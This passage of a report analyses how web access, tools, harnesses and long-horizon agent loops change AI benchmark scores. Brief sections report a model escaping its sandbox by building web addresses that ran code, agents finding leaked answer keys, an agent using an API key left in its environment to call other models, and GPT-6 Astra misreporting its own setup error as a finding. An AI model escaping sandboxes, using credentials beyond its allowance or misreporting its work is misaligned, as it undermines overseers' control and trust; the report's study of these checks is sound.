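| o1 | no | 9.9% |
| Deep Research | yes | 51.5% |

Web access raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.3 points. The reasoning model o1, without web access, scored five times as high as GPT-4o with it, presumably by inferring likely answers from information learned in training. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained to search persistently and change its approach when a search fails, answered about half the questions.

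A weak planner gets so little from the web because a search depends on a series of correct decisions. Suppose a search takes eight in a row. A model that makes each decision correctly 60 percent of the time will finish 1.7 percent of its searches. At 90 percent it will finish 43 percent of them, and at 98 percent it will finish 85 percent. Real searches allow second attempts, so this example exaggerates the effect, but making each decision modestly more accurate can still greatly raise the final score.

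Scores have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists 84.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 87.4 for Claude Fable 5, 90.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.8 for Opus 5. Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens per question. A team of ten copies of a pre-release version scored 93.6 percent, 3.1 points above the best result for a single copy.

The card's summary gives no BrowseComp scores without browsing, so the current gain from browsing is uncertain. But unless Opus 5 can answer nearly all of the questions from memory, browsing adds far more to its score than the 1.3 points it added to GPT-4o's. On questions like these, more capable models gain more from web access, but this may not be because of their size, since Deep Research differed from GPT-4o mainly in its training, which included practice on tasks of this kind.

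### Twelve models on new finance exams

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) measured how much 12 recent models gain from looking things up. The test has 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial exams, covering accounting, tax law, financial planning and banking. About 60 percent are multiple choice. The rest require a figure or a term, a completed form, or an essay.

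Each model answered every question three times without tools, in a single reply, and three times as an agent with a command line and web access. The agents had up to six hours per question. The overall score is the average over the six exams. The score with tools comes from whichever of two or three harnesses suited the model best. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
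|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 0.6 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 3.7 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 5.4 | 48% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.9 | 9.5 | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | 91.0 | 11.1 | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 91.5 | 18.4 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 85.9 | 23.4 | 62% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 62.1 | 86.3 | 24.2 | 64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 74.7 | 15.6 | 38% |
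| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2 | 75.1 | 16.9 | 40% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 | 29.9 | 71% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9 | 75.8 | 24.9 | 51% |

Tools added under 6 points for each of the three best models and at least 15 for each of the seven weakest. The best models had few points left to gain, so this isn't strong evidence that tools substitute for model ability. The share of errors removed doesn't fall steadily as the starting score rises. It averages 50 percent for the six models that started highest and 54 percent for the other six. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.3 Flash started within 1.4 points of each other, but tools removed 38 percent of Kimi K2.6's errors and 71 percent of GLM 5.3 Flash's. GPT-6 Astra gained fewer points than Kimi K2.6 (3.7 compared with 15.6) but more in log-odds (0.90 compared with 0.71).

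Claude Fable 5 is the exception among the top models. It gained only 0.6 points with tools, which isn't much larger than the variation between runs. The reason for the small gain is unclear. Most of the marks it lost without tools were on the tax accountant exam, where it scored 79.4 percent. It is unlikely that those questions are too hard or too oddly marked for tools to help, because GPT-6 Astra lost 26.3 points on that exam without tools but only about 16 points on all six exams together with tools.

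The ranking changed little. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the same three models came top in both. GLM 5.3 Flash moved the most, from 11th to 7th. However, the gap between the best and worst models' scores fell from 45 points to 23.

Weaker models with tools often beat stronger ones without them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with tools beat Gemini 3.8 Flash without them, and GLM 5.3 Flash with tools beat Kimi K3.1 Pro without them. But no open-weight model with tools matched Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra without tools.

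Sugiura and colleagues take the stable ranking as a sign that a model's internal knowledge helps it decide what to look up and how to apply what it finds. That is plausible, but models that know more also tend to reason better and use tools more skilfully, and either advantage could produce the same ranking. Separating these explanations would require models that differ in what they know but are otherwise equally capable.

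The evidence about size is limited to the nine open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. Larger models stored more knowledge, with a correlation of 0.82 between parameter count and the score without tools. The gain from tools follows size less closely. Tools removed 68 percent of the errors made by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with 38 percent for Kimi K2.6, 40 percent for Mistral Large 4 and 64 percent for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has about half as many parameters as each of the other three. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both have 2.8 trillion parameters and differ only in post-training. Their scores without tools were 3.5 points apart, and tools helped them about equally.

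### What the finance models looked up

Without tools, most models erred mainly because they lacked knowledge. They could often describe the purpose of a law correctly but not list its requirements. Arithmetic mistakes were rare. Sugiura and colleagues examined the tool use of four models most closely. These models searched or read the web in 56 to 66 percent of tasks and ran calculations in 9 to 28 percent. They visited the Japanese government's database of laws more than any other site.

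One accounting question depended on a rule that the government amended in March 2026, two months after Claude Fable 5's training cutoff. Without tools, the model twice chose the answer that followed from the old rule and once gave no answer. With tools, it read the current rule and answered correctly all three times.

However, looking things up may not account for the whole gain. When run without tools, five of the open-weight models, including GLM 5.3 Flash and both MiMo models, sometimes kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 131,072 tokens and never gave an answer. Working in many short turns with tools could have prevented some of these failures even if the web had been useless. A test with a command line but no web access would show how much of the gain depends on the web.

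The gains also depend on the harness. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2.6 scored lower with tools than without in their developers' own harnesses. Choosing the best harness for each model also slightly overstates the gains a typical user would get. In Terminus-2, one of the two harnesses that ran all 12 models, every model still improved with tools, by between 0.6 and 29.9 points. The rank correlation was slightly lower, at 0.83.

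### Smaller gains on a general knowledge test

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, found much smaller gains from search. Their benchmark, KINA, has 899 questions from 261 fields, from agronomy to law. They tested four models with and without web search, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
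|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 43.7 | 4.1 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 48.6 | 50.3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 48.9 | 50.4 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 2.6 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.2 | 58.3 | 5.2 | 11% |

The weakest and the strongest models gained the most. Jin and colleagues suggest that search fills gaps in a weaker model's knowledge, while a stronger model can combine the evidence it finds into a sound argument. They also warn that five runs are too few to establish a U-shaped pattern.

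A simpler explanation is that the search tools differ. Each model used its own developer's search, and Google has built search engines for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-5.4's gains are also hard to tell from noise, because its scores with search have margins of error of 1.2 to 1.8 points.

Among small Qwen3.5 models on the same benchmark, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 14.8 points. At that rate, Gemini's gain from search matches the gain from making a model 2.2 times larger, and GPT-5.4's gain at high effort matches the gain from making it 1.3 times larger. This comparison is rough because the frontier models are probably far larger than any of these Qwen models.

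The format of the questions may explain why search added so little. Each question lists several statements, and the ten options are different combinations of them. A model that looks up one statement still has to judge the others. The benchmark also keeps only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong, which removes many that a quick search would answer. The finance exams, by contrast, mostly test rules that a government website sets out in full.

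The models tested on KINA are also older than those tested on the finance exams. Newer models might search more effectively and gain more from it, so the difference between the two benchmarks may not come from the questions alone.

### Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, developers have published scores on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools, so the gain from tools can be compared across generations of models. The exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, some with images, chosen to be hard even for specialists and not answerable with a quick search. The tools usually include web search and code execution, so the gain can't be attributed to web access alone.

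The 2025 figures below, and the score without tools for Claude Opus 4.6, come from the developers' launch announcements. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* records the scores on DeepSeek's model card, and the web page *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the scores for Claude Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.8 scores are from the July system card. The scores for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September.

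| Model | Released | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 10.4 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 12.6 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 13.0 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
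| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Aug 2026 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10% |

Among Anthropic's models, the gain fell from about 13 points to 4 in under a year. But DeepSeek's model, released in August 2026, gained more than any other in the table. It started from 42.7 percent, close to where Claude Opus 4.6 had started six months earlier. The gain therefore seems to depend more on how much a model can do by itself than on when it came out.

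The gain narrows less when measured as the share of errors removed. For Anthropic's models, that share stayed between 14 and 22 percent until Fable 5.1, where it fell to 10 percent, the only clear drop. GPT-5, the weakest model in the table, gained less than Opus 4.6 by either measure. This would fit the pattern in which mid-sized models gain most from a tool, but the two models come from different companies with different search tools.

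Some of the narrowing also comes from changes in how Anthropic ran the test. In the July card, Opus 5 scored 56.3 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them, a gain of 8.4 points. In the September card, the same model gained 7.0 points. Anthropic restricted which web pages the models could open between the two cards, though ordinary variation could also explain a difference this small. The token limit per question with tools also fell, from 3 million for Claude Mythos Preview to 1 million for the later models.

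The scores with tools appear to have stopped rising. Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all scored between 63.6 and 65.0 percent with tools, while their scores without tools ranged from 56.6 to 60.9 percent. The gain from tools shrank from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 mostly because the score without tools rose while the score with tools barely changed.

Faulty questions may partly explain why the gain from tools narrowed. Jin and colleagues cite an audit that found about 29 percent of the exam's biology and chemistry answers conflicted with published research. If the answer key were wrong for 20 percent of all the questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 80 percent. Excluding the errors caused by the key, tools would have removed 21 percent of Fable 5.1's errors instead of 10 percent, and about a third of Opus 4.6's instead of 22 percent. The gain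 would still have narrowed, but less sharply.

### Answers that are already online

Web search, unlike a calculator, can inflate a model's benchmark score. Once a benchmark is public, people discuss its questions, copy them into datasets and post the answers. A model that searches for the text of a question may find the answer key, which raises its score but doesn't help it answer new questions.

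The problem existed before models could browse the web. RETRO's database contained some of the same text as its test sets, so part of its improvement came from copying. Borgeaud and colleagues measured the overlap and found that retrieval still helped on passages that shared little or no text with the database.

Leaked answers account for a larger share of a model's measured gain from tools when the legitimate gain is smaller. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 had found leaked answers to 5 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. It fails about 39 percent of the questions without tools, so the leaks would have added about 2 points, or half of its measured gain from tools.

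Anthropic uses a blocklist to stop the search and page-reading tools from returning sites known to discuss this exam. A second model reads all the transcripts and flags any in which the tested model seems to have found an answer on such a site, and confirmed cases count as wrong. The page-reading tool can open only web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. Anthropic added this rule after finding that a model could get around the limits of its sandbox by building web addresses that ran code through outside services.

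Cheating that such checks missed at first and caught later has had little effect on scores. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 percent after an improved check found three more instances of cheating. The checks can still miss cases, because a blocklist covers only known sites and a reviewing model can fail to recognise a leaked answer on an unfamiliar page.

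Sugiura and colleagues used new exams, but this mainly protects the scores without tools, because the exam boards and a preparatory school had already put the answers online. They therefore instructed the agents not to consult answer keys and had another model check a shortened record of every attempt. In the main harness, it found 8 attempts out of 11,556 in which an agent gave the correct answer after it had appeared in a search result. None of those agents had searched for an answer key, and several had tried to exclude answer pages from their results, but the researchers still scored all eight attempts as zero. Four of the eight were among DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 963 attempts, so such leaks can't explain a gain of 18 points.

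New exams don't fully protect the scores without tools either. None of the nine open-weight models has a published training cutoff, and several came out after the exams took place, so their training data may have included some of the questions. Newer models' training data may also include questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has been public since early 2025. If those models learned some of its answers, their scores without tools would rise, and the gain from tools would shrink for a reason unrelated to ability.

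An agent with internet access can also get answers from other models. In early runs excluded from their results, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally omitted the diagrams from an inheritance tax question and left a key for a paid AI service in the agents' environment. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the key and used it eight times to have Google's Gemini models read formulas and diagrams. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 59 calls to other models, asking them to solve the problem, check its calculations and identify the past exam the question came from. The instructions did not forbid this, and the researchers note that it may not count as cheating. But such a score would partly measure the other models' knowledge, so researchers testing the effect of web access need to control which services an agent can reach as well as which pages it can read.

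## Agents that act over many steps

Browsing is one example of a loop in which an agent acts, sees the result and chooses its next action. When the results come back as images, the agent can also use programs that people operate by looking at a screen. The agent preparing a tax return, for example, might read a photo of a receipt, type the amount into a spreadsheet, look at the spreadsheet and open the next photo.

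If a model misreads a price when answering a single question, it gets one answer wrong. When an agent prepares a tax return over many steps, the output of each step becomes input to later ones, so a price misread on one receipt ends up in the total, the tax and the finished return. But the later steps also give the agent a chance to catch the mistake, for example when the total doesn't match a bank statement.

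### How errors compound

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At a success rate of 99 percent per step, H is about 69 steps, and at 99.5 percent it is about 138. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles H.

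*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent is easy to miss on a single-step benchmark, but it doubles the length of task an agent can finish.

The same arithmetic affects whether an addition looks like a substitute for model size or a complement to it. Suppose a tool halves the error rate per step for both a small model and a large one:

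| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Success per step | 90% to 95% | 99% to 99.5% |
| Success on a 50-step task | 0.5% to 7.7% | 60.5% to 77.8% |
| Steps completed half the time | 6.6 to 13.5 | 69 to 138 |

The small model gains ten times as many percentage points as the large model on single steps, but the large model gains more than twice as many as the small one on the 50-step task. The length of task that each model can complete roughly doubles.

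Error correction can matter more than avoiding errors in the first place. If the agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that errs on 5 percent of steps but repairs 90 percent of its errors can complete 138 steps half the time, twice as many as an agent that errs on 1 percent and repairs nothing. (This ignores the extra steps that repairs take.)

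An agent can repair a mistake only if it gets some sign that something went wrong and can undo what it did. A program that crashes returns an error message, but a misread price can look plausible. Submitting a tax return is harder to undo than changing a spreadsheet cell.

### Execution length by model size

Sinha's group also tested how long real models can carry out a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "grape" is −15, the total goes from 0 to 40 to 25. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

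The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first step. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of being error-free by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

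Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish, although each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law. The smaller models already knew how to do each step, but the larger ones repeated it more reliably. Combining several answers a model produced in parallel did not give the same improvement.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. Two possible causes are the growing length of the input and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the total it started from was wrong.

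When the earlier answers were all correct, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When some were wrong, even the largest models became less accurate, and accuracy fell further with more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. One explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

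So increasing size helped models cope with a long history but not with one that contained errors. Reasoning before each answer helped with errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. For models without reasoning, removing old turns from the input reduced the problem, while prompting them to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

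An agent can't always discard its history, because it may need to know why an earlier attempt failed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model, describes a harness that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a session when its input fills up. This preserves details that a summary might lose, but a wrong note could mislead the agent later.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one turn. At 80 percent accuracy or higher, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, failed at even four additions without reasoning. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100, so this difference came from training and extra computation rather than size.

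The adding task is artificial, and a short program could do it without error. It is most informative about steps that require judgment and so can't be left to a program. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, including simulated housework and online shopping. They describe success on the adding task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

### METR's time horizon

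METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, not the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which we can write as

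P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply P falls as t grows. When t equals h, P is one half.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later METR figures of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every 7 months. In January 2026, it revised its estimate for the period since 2023 to about 4.3 months.

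METR warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people 8 hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). METR later introduced a harder set, but acknowledged at the time that relatively few of its tasks were beyond the newest models (METR, 2026). If a model passes nearly every task, the data can show that its time horizon is long but not how long.

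GPT-5's results also show where the simple compounding formula fails. In six runs of each task that takes a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random and independent, with a 50 percent chance of success on each run, it would pass all six runs on fewer than 2 percent of tasks. Many of its failures must therefore come from something in the task that it consistently can't do. Making fewer random mistakes would not fix those failures, though a tool or better training might.

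The horizon is specific to METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. The human times also measure how long the tasks take someone new to the project, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day's work by an employee who knows the codebase and the customers.

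The trend shows that equipped models have improved rapidly, but we can't tell how much the loop adds without scores for the same models outside it. The trend also isn't evidence about model size, because the models differ in training and harness too.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much they depend on intermediate steps. GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about three minutes, and horizons measured this way have doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR used different tasks, so dividing its horizon by this one wouldn't give the gain from working in steps.

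### One network for text, games and robots

In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind described Gato, an early attempt to combine perception and action in one network. They converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into one kind of sequence. They then trained the network, mostly on recordings of specialised agents, to predict the next piece of text or the next action. With the same parameters, the network could caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

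Gato scored at least half as well as the expert agents on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. The researchers trained it at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger versions performed better when trained on the same amount of data. They kept the largest version small enough to control a robot in real time.

The Gato results showed that one network could learn many kinds of task, and that larger versions did better over the range of sizes tested. They were weaker evidence that learning one kind of task helps with another. When the researchers trained Gato on a few examples of new tasks, its earlier training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing.

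Later work on robots found more transfer, especially in large models. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) started with models trained on images and text from the web and taught them to output robot movements. On tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, the 5-billion-parameter version succeeded 44 percent of the time and the 55-billion-parameter version 63 percent. A 5-billion-parameter version without the web training succeeded 9 percent of the time.

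The Open X-Embodiment Collaboration (2023) then combined data from 22 kinds of robot. For laboratories with little data of their own, a small model trained on the combined data beat the models they had been using. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the small model did worse than one trained only on data from that laboratory's robot, but a 55-billion-parameter model did better. This resembles the result for speech and text, where only a large enough model benefited from learning both. But the large robot model had also been trained on web data, so its size may not fully explain the improvement.

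### Using a computer from screenshots

A computer agent's harness takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, which works out what the screen shows and what to do next. To press "Save", the model writes a request to click at a position, such as 812 pixels across and 440 down. The harness moves the pointer, clicks, waits a moment and takes another screenshot. With typing, scrolling and dragging as well, the agent can use almost any program made for people, so developers don't have to train a network on every kind of control or build a separate tool for each program.

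This method introduces errors that a direct call to a program would avoid:

- The model recognises the right button but gives a position slightly outside it, and clicks "Delete" instead.
- The harness takes the screenshot before the page has finished loading, so the next click lands on something that has moved.
- The agent types an amount while the cursor is in the wrong box.
- A form looks complete, but a required field or a warning is further down the page.

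An agent that clicks the wrong thing may see its mistake in another screenshot, but only if it checks before going on. The consequences also depend on what it clicked. In an internal test, OpenAI gave models computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful behaviour, using a simple harness without its usual protections. GPT-6 Astra had bad outcomes in 2.4 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

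### Zooming and cropping with code

Models have particular trouble with small details because they may receive a reduced copy of the screen. Suppose a harness shrinks a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,280 by 720. An icon 24 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide, smaller than one 14-pixel patch. If the model can run code on the original screenshot, it can crop a 1,280-by-720 region and view it at full size, where the icon is 24 pixels wide again.

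The agent then has to convert positions in the crop back to positions on the screen. If the crop's top left corner is at (2000, 1000) on the screen and the icon is at (400, 300) within the crop, the agent should click at (2400, 1300).

Code can also rotate a sideways photo or increase its contrast. On the receipt, enlarging the line for the lamp might let the model see that the price is 64.90 rather than 84.90. But cropping can't restore detail that the camera never captured, and it can remove useful context. A close view of a "Save" button doesn't show which of two open windows it belongs to.

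*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models locate items in screenshots of professional software. The targets cover only 0.07 percent of the screen on average, and the best existing model found 18.9 percent of them. A method that used a second model to suggest where to look, and then searched smaller and smaller regions, found 48.1 percent without further training.

Newer models score much higher than older ones even without cropping. OpenAI reports that, without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7 percent. It also lists 87.3 percent for Claude Fable 5, but notes that this score comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Cropping added 29 points in 2025 but could add at most 7.3 to Astra's score. On this test, cropping seems to substitute for model ability, though it might help more with harder images.

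### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can complete whole computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, rather than just find a button. It has 369 tasks in real programs, and scripts check whether the computer ends up in the right state. People completed about 72 percent of the tasks, while the best model completed 12 percent.

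The developers' announcements show how fast scores rose after that:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 14.9% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | January 2025 | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.7% |

The last two scores are from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Developers also trained the newer models specifically to use computers, and the table doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of size.

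OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent. All three scores cover only the tasks that work without internet access. Astra's simulated running time was about 40 minutes per task, and Sol's was about 75.

These are partial scores, which give credit for unfinished tasks, so Astra did not necessarily complete 72.6 percent of them. Partial scores can be much higher than completion rates. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) describes a benchmark of 36 sales tasks from the software company Rox. Most leading models averaged 85 to 91 percent, but the best systems fully completed only about 30 percent of the tasks. Such a gap can arise when tasks have many requirements. For example, a model that meets each of ten independent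 requirements 89 percent of the time meets all ten only 31 percent of the time.

Comparing the two OpenAI models suggests that locating things on the screen is no longer the main obstacle. Astra made about two thirds fewer errors than Sol on ScreenSpot-Pro, but lost only a fifth less credit on OSWorld 2.0. If wrong clicks caused most of the lost credit, we would expect a larger improvement there. The tests use different programs, though, and many targets in OSWorld 2.0 may have been easy for both models to find.

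Video games also test how well agents act through a screen over long periods. In *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game, an agent has to plan ahead as well as click the right things. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent at that difficulty but 17 percent at the highest, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

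### Agents doing Epoch AI's own work

Benchmarks such as OSWorld specify the goal clearly enough for a program to check the result, but much paid work isn't specified that clearly. Epoch AI therefore gave agents tasks that its own staff do regularly and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees.

In the first round, published in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, studying AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

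Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They point out that this doesn't mean the models could do 65 percent of the job, because those requirements may have been the easier ones, and a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes in every piece of work.

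Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that depended on judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, without identifying its own setup as the cause. After such an error, every later step could follow correctly from the results and still lead to a false conclusion.

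Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a crowded chart, while a human designer given the same task made a simple one. An agent gets no error message when a chart is too crowded, so it has to judge the quality of its own work.

Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to improve their work by reviewing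 it.

An employee criticized for a crowded chart can do better next time, but current agents may be poor at this kind of learning. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, frontier models playing the board game *Earthborne Rangers* showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert players. Those models are older than the ones in the November test, and a single game is limited evidence about learning at work.

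The Remote Labor Index, a larger test of paid work, gives lower scores but also shows rapid progress. It uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher figure, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3 percent.

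Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now uses agents to partly automate this small part of its work.

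## How much of an agent's score comes from its harness

Every agent score in the previous section came from a model inside a harness, and another harness might have produced a different score. The harness controls what the model can see and do at each step:

- which tools it offers and how it describes them
- what stays in the model's input when a task runs long
- whether the model gets another try after an error
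- how many tokens, steps or hours the model can spend
- whether one copy of the model does everything or several copies divide the work

The agent with 200 receipts could produce three different tax returns with the same model, depending on its harness. One harness might keep every photo in the model's input. Another might replace the older photos with a summary and lose the mark beside a tax-exempt item. A third might give 50 receipts to each of four copies of the model and have a fifth copy add up the totals.

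*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases where changing the harness made a very large difference to a model's score. On a short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in a coding harness and 34 percent in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent. By contrast, six leading models in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Anyone comparing two models in different harnesses could easily credit a model with a lead that came from its harness. The large drops are extreme cases, though, and don't show how much the choice between two good harnesses matters.

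### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in four increasingly elaborate harnesses on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small website. The first harness offered only a command line and Python. The second used OpenAI's own format for tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and another model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

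The GPT-4 figures that Aschenbrenner quoted come from this experiment, which measured separately the effects that his summary combines. In the simplest harness, OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score from 5 to 30 percent. Together, METR's additions to the harness raised it only from 30 to 38 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness raised the score about as much as post-training had, and roughly three times as much as the harness additions had.

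A bad harness could still do damage. Two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

METR designed its additions mainly for GPT-4, which may have exaggerated GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the version of GPT-4 without post-training, so the 5 percent figure may be too low.

### How much models and harnesses each explain

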